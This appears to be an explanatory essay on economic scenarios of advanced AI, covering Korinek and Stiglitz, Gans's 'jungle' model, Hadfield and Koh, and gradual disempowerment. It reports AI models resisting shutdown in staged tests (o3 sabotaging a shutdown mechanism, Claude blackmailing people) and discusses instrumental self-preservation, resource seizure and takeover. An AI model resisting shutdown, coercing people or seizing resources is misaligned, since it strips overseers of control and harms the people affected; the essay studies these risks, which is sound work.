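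Brunei and Qatar had monarchs before they had oil wealth, so they do not show that a democracy would lose its institutions in this way. Norway has oil and remains democratic. But Cowen points out that Norway would be about as rich as Sweden or Denmark without oil, whereas Brunei and Qatar would probably be much poorer. An economy in which machines did nearly all the work would depend on those machines even more than Qatar depends on gas.

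Trammell and Ho take the danger seriously but do not think it is inevitable. Democracy and the welfare state may have spread partly because elites needed workers, who could strike if they had no say. But nearly every developed country makes large transfers to people whose labor has little market value, including the elderly and the disabled. The comparison is imperfect because most voters expect to grow old and today's pensions depend on workers' taxes.

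Trammell and Ho describe an extreme option for people who want a stronger guarantee. Citizens would legally own valuable equipment and have a device that could shut it down, so they could withdraw their machines from production as striking workers withdraw their labor. Trammell and Ho acknowledge that the idea may sound cartoonish and that a badly designed version could endanger critical infrastructure.

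## How does the argument relate to AI risk, and where do the authors stand now?

Korinek and Stiglitz draw on writing about AI risk to explain why the AI agents in the second scenario use resources for their own ends. In 2008 the computer scientist Stephen Omohundro argued that a sufficiently intelligent system would pursue certain intermediate objectives whatever its final goal. Korinek and Stiglitz list self-preservation, self-improvement and the accumulation of resources. For example, an AI system whose only goal is to prove theorems can't prove any after someone switches it off, and it can prove more if it becomes smarter or gets more computers. It therefore has reason to pursue survival and wealth even if nobody programs it to value them. AI safety researchers now call this idea instrumental convergence.

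Some AI models have since resisted shutdown in tests. Hadfield and Koh (2025), in *An Economy of AI Agents*, cite experiments in which OpenAI's o3 sabotaged a shutdown mechanism and Anthropic's Claude tended to blackmail people it believed were trying to shut it down. The tests were staged, and the models may have been imitating stories in their training data. The experiments also provide little evidence about whether AI systems would accumulate resources.

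Omohundro's argument implies that an AI agent would be a consumer in the economic sense, because it would use electricity for its own ends and not, like an ordinary machine, because its owner expects to profit. Korinek can therefore model the upkeep of machines in the same way as human subsistence.

The philosopher Nick Bostrom drew a more violent conclusion. In his best-known example, an AI programmed to make as many paperclips as possible kills people because their bodies contain useful raw materials. Korinek and Stiglitz mention this possibility only in a footnote, and the AI agents in their scenario buy what they need, as a company would. Their argument therefore requires AI agents to outbid humans and to keep paying for what they use, but it doesn't require AI to be hostile or able to defeat humans by force.

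### Would property rights hold?

Omohundro's reasoning does not limit an AI agent to lawful means. An agent that gathers resources because they serve its goal would buy land only as long as buying it cost less than seizing it. It could also gain a lot by seizing land from humans, which in the earlier example would let the machine population nearly quadruple.

In another footnote, Korinek and Stiglitz observe that the people who set and enforced property rights were not always the most intelligent, and that humans could threaten to switch off or destroy the computers that AI agents run on. They think this might work if AI is fairly close to humans in intelligence, but that if the gap grows too large, humans might have no more control than a two-year-old trying to enforce property rights against adults.

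A two-year-old can inherit a house and keep it because adults enforce the law against one another. AI agents might uphold human ownership for a similar reason if they relied on the same legal system to trade among themselves. But they might instead agree on rules that protected only AI agents. European settlers in North America relied on property law among themselves while taking land from Native Americans, including land reserved for them by treaty.

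### An economy where the strong take from the weak

Joshua Gans, one of the organizers of the 2017 conference, dropped the assumption that agents have to trade for what they want. *Self-Regulating Artificial General Intelligence* (Gans 2018) uses a model known as the jungle, in which a stronger agent can take everything a weaker one has. If an AI in this model is stronger than every human and always has a use for more resources, it ends up with all the resources.

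Gans then supposed that the AI starts with no strength and has to spend resources to gain it. It keeps going as long as it can seize more from the next person than it costs to become strong enough to do so. Gans gives only general conditions, but a simple case shows how they work. Rank humans by strength from 0 to 1, and spread one unit of resources evenly among them. An AI of strength y can then seize y units, which leaves it with

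y − c(y)

after it has paid the cost of its strength, c(y). If c(y) = y²/4, each further step costs less than it brings in, and the AI takes everything. If c(y) = y², the AI stops at y = 1/2. It has then robbed the weaker half of humanity, spent 1/4 of a unit on power and kept 1/4 for making paperclips.

Gans argues that the AI may not take everything even when doing so would serve its goal. He assumes that an AI can improve itself only by employing other AIs with specialized goals, so gaining power would require a specialist in gaining power. A paperclip-making AI that switched on such a specialist would have the same problem as people who switch on a superintelligence. The specialist would be stronger, have a different goal and take the paperclip maker's resources too. The paperclip maker would then produce nothing, so it never switches the specialist on. It can still employ research specialists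 to improve how it makes paperclips, because they have no power to take its resources.

The paperclip maker might try to design a specialist that handed over what it seized and then stopped. Gans doubts this would work, because the specialist could never be completely sure that it had finished and so might keep accumulating power. Bostrom made a similar point about an AI told to make exactly one million paperclips, which might use more and more resources to check its count.

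The result fails if an AI can make itself more powerful and still keep its original goals. Gans acknowledges this and leaves the question to AI researchers and philosophers. He also writes that the paper is not a call for complacency.

Gans concludes that AIs without the power to seize resources would have to trade for them, and so could not make humans worse off. That conclusion does not hold in an economy where people live on wages, because an AI agent that never steals can still push rents up and wages down. Humans could therefore lose the Malthusian race even if Gans is right about self-restraint.

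### Should AI agents own property?

Korinek and Stiglitz pointed out in 2017 that machines already traded securities, placed orders and made payments. They added that an observer from another planet might not be able to tell whether humans controlled Apple and Google or the other way round. Hadfield and Koh consider the legal problems that arise as AI systems carry out more of these transactions. They use "AI agent" more broadly than Korinek does, to mean systems that carry out long, complex tasks with little supervision, often on behalf of a person or company.

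If such an agent breaks a contract, someone has to pay. One solution is to register every agent to a person or company that is legally responsible for whatever it does. But the law rarely holds people liable for things they could not foresee or prevent, and someone who told an agent to make $1 million may have little idea how it would do it. Hadfield and Koh also consider treating AI agents like corporations, which can sue and be sued in their own names. The agents would then need their own assets for a court to seize.

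This would weaken one of the protections in Korinek's model, in which humans keep the land and AI agents have no property rights. Lawmakers might give AI agents those rights just so that victims get compensated. They could reduce the danger by allowing agents to hold cash or insurance but not land or permanent rights to energy.

Hadfield and Koh describe another way markets could fail humans, based on a model by Jeffrey Ely and Balázs Szentes. In the model, AI can produce either goods for humans or more AI. Some "mutant" machines copy themselves faster than they should, and buyers can't reliably tell them from the others, so prices cannot steer resources away from them. The mutants spread until all economic activity consists of AI producing AI, and human consumption falls to zero.

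### Losing influence without a takeover

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) builds on the 2017 paper. It cites Korinek and Stiglitz for the Malthusian race and for the argument that AI could replace human thinking in nearly every field, whereas earlier technologies automated narrow tasks. It extends the argument from the economy to culture and government.

According to Kulveit and colleagues, institutions serve people because people can deliberately influence them, by voting, striking or choosing what to buy, and because institutions need people to function. In the United States, workers receive about 60% of national output and consumer spending accounts for about 70%. If AI replaced workers, businesses would need people less as employees, and people would have less to spend as customers.

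Governments need people as taxpayers, officials and soldiers. A government that raised most of its revenue from AI companies would have less reason to keep its citizens productive or content, much as Cowen argued about oil states. Such a government would also have less to fear from its citizens. Human soldiers and police officers can refuse to attack a crowd, which limits what a ruler can order, but an automated force might not refuse.

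Culture has depended on people too. An ideology that destroyed its followers usually died out with them, but AI systems could keep spreading one that harmed humans. Kulveit and colleagues give a mild early example. In 2023, Microsoft's Bing chatbot sometimes adopted a volatile personality called Sydney. Users posted their conversations with it online, and the posts became training data for later models. A few lines of prompting could then produce similar behavior in models from other companies.

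In this account, companies, governments and individuals adopt AI because it benefits them, and those who hold back fall behind their competitors. No AI agent has to own property or plan to take over. Kulveit and colleagues therefore argue that making each AI system do what its designers intend is not enough. People might remain prosperous but lose their say over how society develops, or they might eventually be unable to meet their basic needs.

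The argument also casts doubt on the remedies that Korinek and Stiglitz propose, all of which rely on government. If people live on public transfers, they depend more on a state that depends less on them. Kulveit and colleagues suggest some similar measures, including limits on AI ownership of assets and progressive taxes on AI revenue. But they expect restrictions on AI to be mostly stopgaps, because the more output a restriction sacrifices, the more people gain by getting around it.

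A serious objection is that people with obedient AI systems would have the means and the motive to prevent gradual disempowerment. The owner of a data center has no reason to run it if nobody benefits. Voters could ask an AI adviser whether a proposed law would reduce their influence, and if the advice was honest, they could protect themselves better than they can today. On this view, humans would lose control only if AI systems did not serve them faithfully or if a few powerful people used AI against everyone else. Both dangers are already familiar, so gradual disempowerment would not be a separate problem.

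Kulveit and colleagues would reply that good advice does not remove competition. Governments have had good scientific advice about climate change for decades, but each country still gains by leaving the costs to others. Competition can also change who owns the economy. Suppose two investors start with equal wealth and each earn 10% a year. If one spends half of that income and the other reinvests all of it, the second will be about ten times as rich as the first after 50 years. Over time, more of the economy belongs to those who spend the least on human consumption. However, the richer investor is still human and could decide to spend the money. The objection is therefore strongest if people keep real control over what they own, which Korinek and Stiglitz also assume.

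### Could anyone halt AI progress?

Korinek and Stiglitz do not say whether slowing or halting AI would be desirable, but they doubt it would be feasible. They expect superintelligence to follow AGI quickly, because intelligent machines would speed up research. A government that waited for AGI would have little time to act, so governments might have to halt development well before AGI became possible.

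Their other reason, the graduate student in a garage, now looks weaker. Hadfield and Koh point out that even governments and universities cannot reproduce the leading companies' models, because training them costs too much. For now, a regulator could concentrate on a small number of companies. But if computing keeps getting cheaper at the pace Korinek and Stiglitz assume, a training run that costs $1 billion would cost about $1 million 20 years later, even without better methods. As the cost fell, a lasting halt would have to cover more and more people.

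Rivalry between countries is a more immediate obstacle. Kulveit and colleagues warn that if some countries give up the economic benefits of AI to protect their citizens' influence, the most powerful economies may be those whose citizens have the least. A halt would face the same difficulty without an international agreement.

### Stiglitz's later statements

Stiglitz has since supported binding international limits on AI. He signed the *Global Call for AI Red Lines* (2025), which urges governments to agree by the end of 2026 on enforceable bans on the most dangerous uses and behaviors of AI. The text warns that AI could soon far surpass human capabilities and that many experts expect meaningful human control to become increasingly difficult. It lists mass unemployment among the risks, along with engineered pandemics and large-scale manipulation. The campaign gives examples of possible bans,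 such as on letting AI launch nuclear weapons, but does not endorse any specific one. Signing the call does not commit Stiglitz to the long-run scenarios in the 2017 paper.

During Joe Biden's presidency, Stiglitz and Korinek discussed the long run at an online event hosted by the Centre for the Governance of AI (GovAI), a research organization that was then part of the University of Oxford. According to the transcript, GovAI's *Joseph Stiglitz & Anton Korinek on AI and Inequality*, neither mentioned superintelligence by name, but Korinek asked about AI that could do essentially everything human workers do. Stiglitz replied that nobody knows whether or when this will happen, but that social scientists should prepare for it, just as doctors should train for more than colds. He feared that a few people might control the technology while everyone else became, in effect, serfs. In that scenario,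 the danger comes from the human owners of AI rather than from AI agents that own themselves.

Stiglitz opposed a universal basic income for the next 30 to 40 years because he thought the transition to clean energy and other public investment would require a lot of labor. When Korinek asked whether faster AI progress would change this timeline, Stiglitz said he could not see a surplus of labor in that period even with very rapid progress. This assumes that much of the work would still need people. If machines could build wind farms and care for the elderly more cheaply than people, there could be few jobs for humans even with plenty of work to do.

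In March 2026, Stiglitz was mainly concerned about the transition. He told Fortune that technology leaders were promoting AI while pushing for smaller government, which would leave the state less able to help displaced workers (Gioino, 2026, *Nobel laureate Joe Stiglitz says not only can AI take your job*). He compared this with the Great Depression, when farming needed fewer workers but the United States had no good way to move the rest into other jobs until the Second World War. He and Korinek had made the same comparison in 2017.

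Stiglitz has become more hopeful about the long run. He warns about a badly managed transition but thinks AI may afterward become a worker's most useful colleague, according to a summary by Columbia's Center for Political Economy, *Joseph Stiglitz says buckle up before the great AI 'reallocation' era arrives* (2026). He told Gioino that he used AI like a team of fast research assistants, and compared "intelligence assisting" technology to the microscope and the telescope. In 2017, he and Korinek discussed the same idea but thought AI was more likely to replace human labor than to assist it. Stiglitz still does not expect a good outcome without government action. In November 2026 he called for a progressive AI agenda to balance the interests of winners and losers, the Hindustan Times reported in *Progressive AI agenda required for a balance between winners, losers* (2026).

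### Korinek's later work and his role at Anthropic

Korinek has continued to study economies in which AI systems use resources for their own purposes, most recently in his work with Lockwood on how to tax such systems. He is now on leave from the University of Virginia to head Transformative AI Economic Studies at Anthropic, according to the university (Buie-Moltz, in *UVA Darden Professor Helps Organize National Statement on AI and the Economy*). Anthropic has a large financial interest in the technology, although Korinek published the main ideas discussed here years earlier.

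In July 2026, Korinek and three other researchers organized a public statement warning that AI could transform the economy more than the Industrial Revolution did, and much faster. More than 200 economists and AI researchers signed it, including 16 Nobel laureates. They called for more research and for policies and institutions that would help AI complement human abilities and benefit society. The Stanford Digital Economy Lab's announcement, *We Must Act Now* (2026), does not mention superintelligence or AI agents competing with humans for land and energy.

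In the announcement, Korinek said that societies had decades to adapt to steam, electricity and computers, but "AI may give us only a few years". He argued that societies could not improvise new institutions during the transformation, and that waiting for certainty would mean acting too late.
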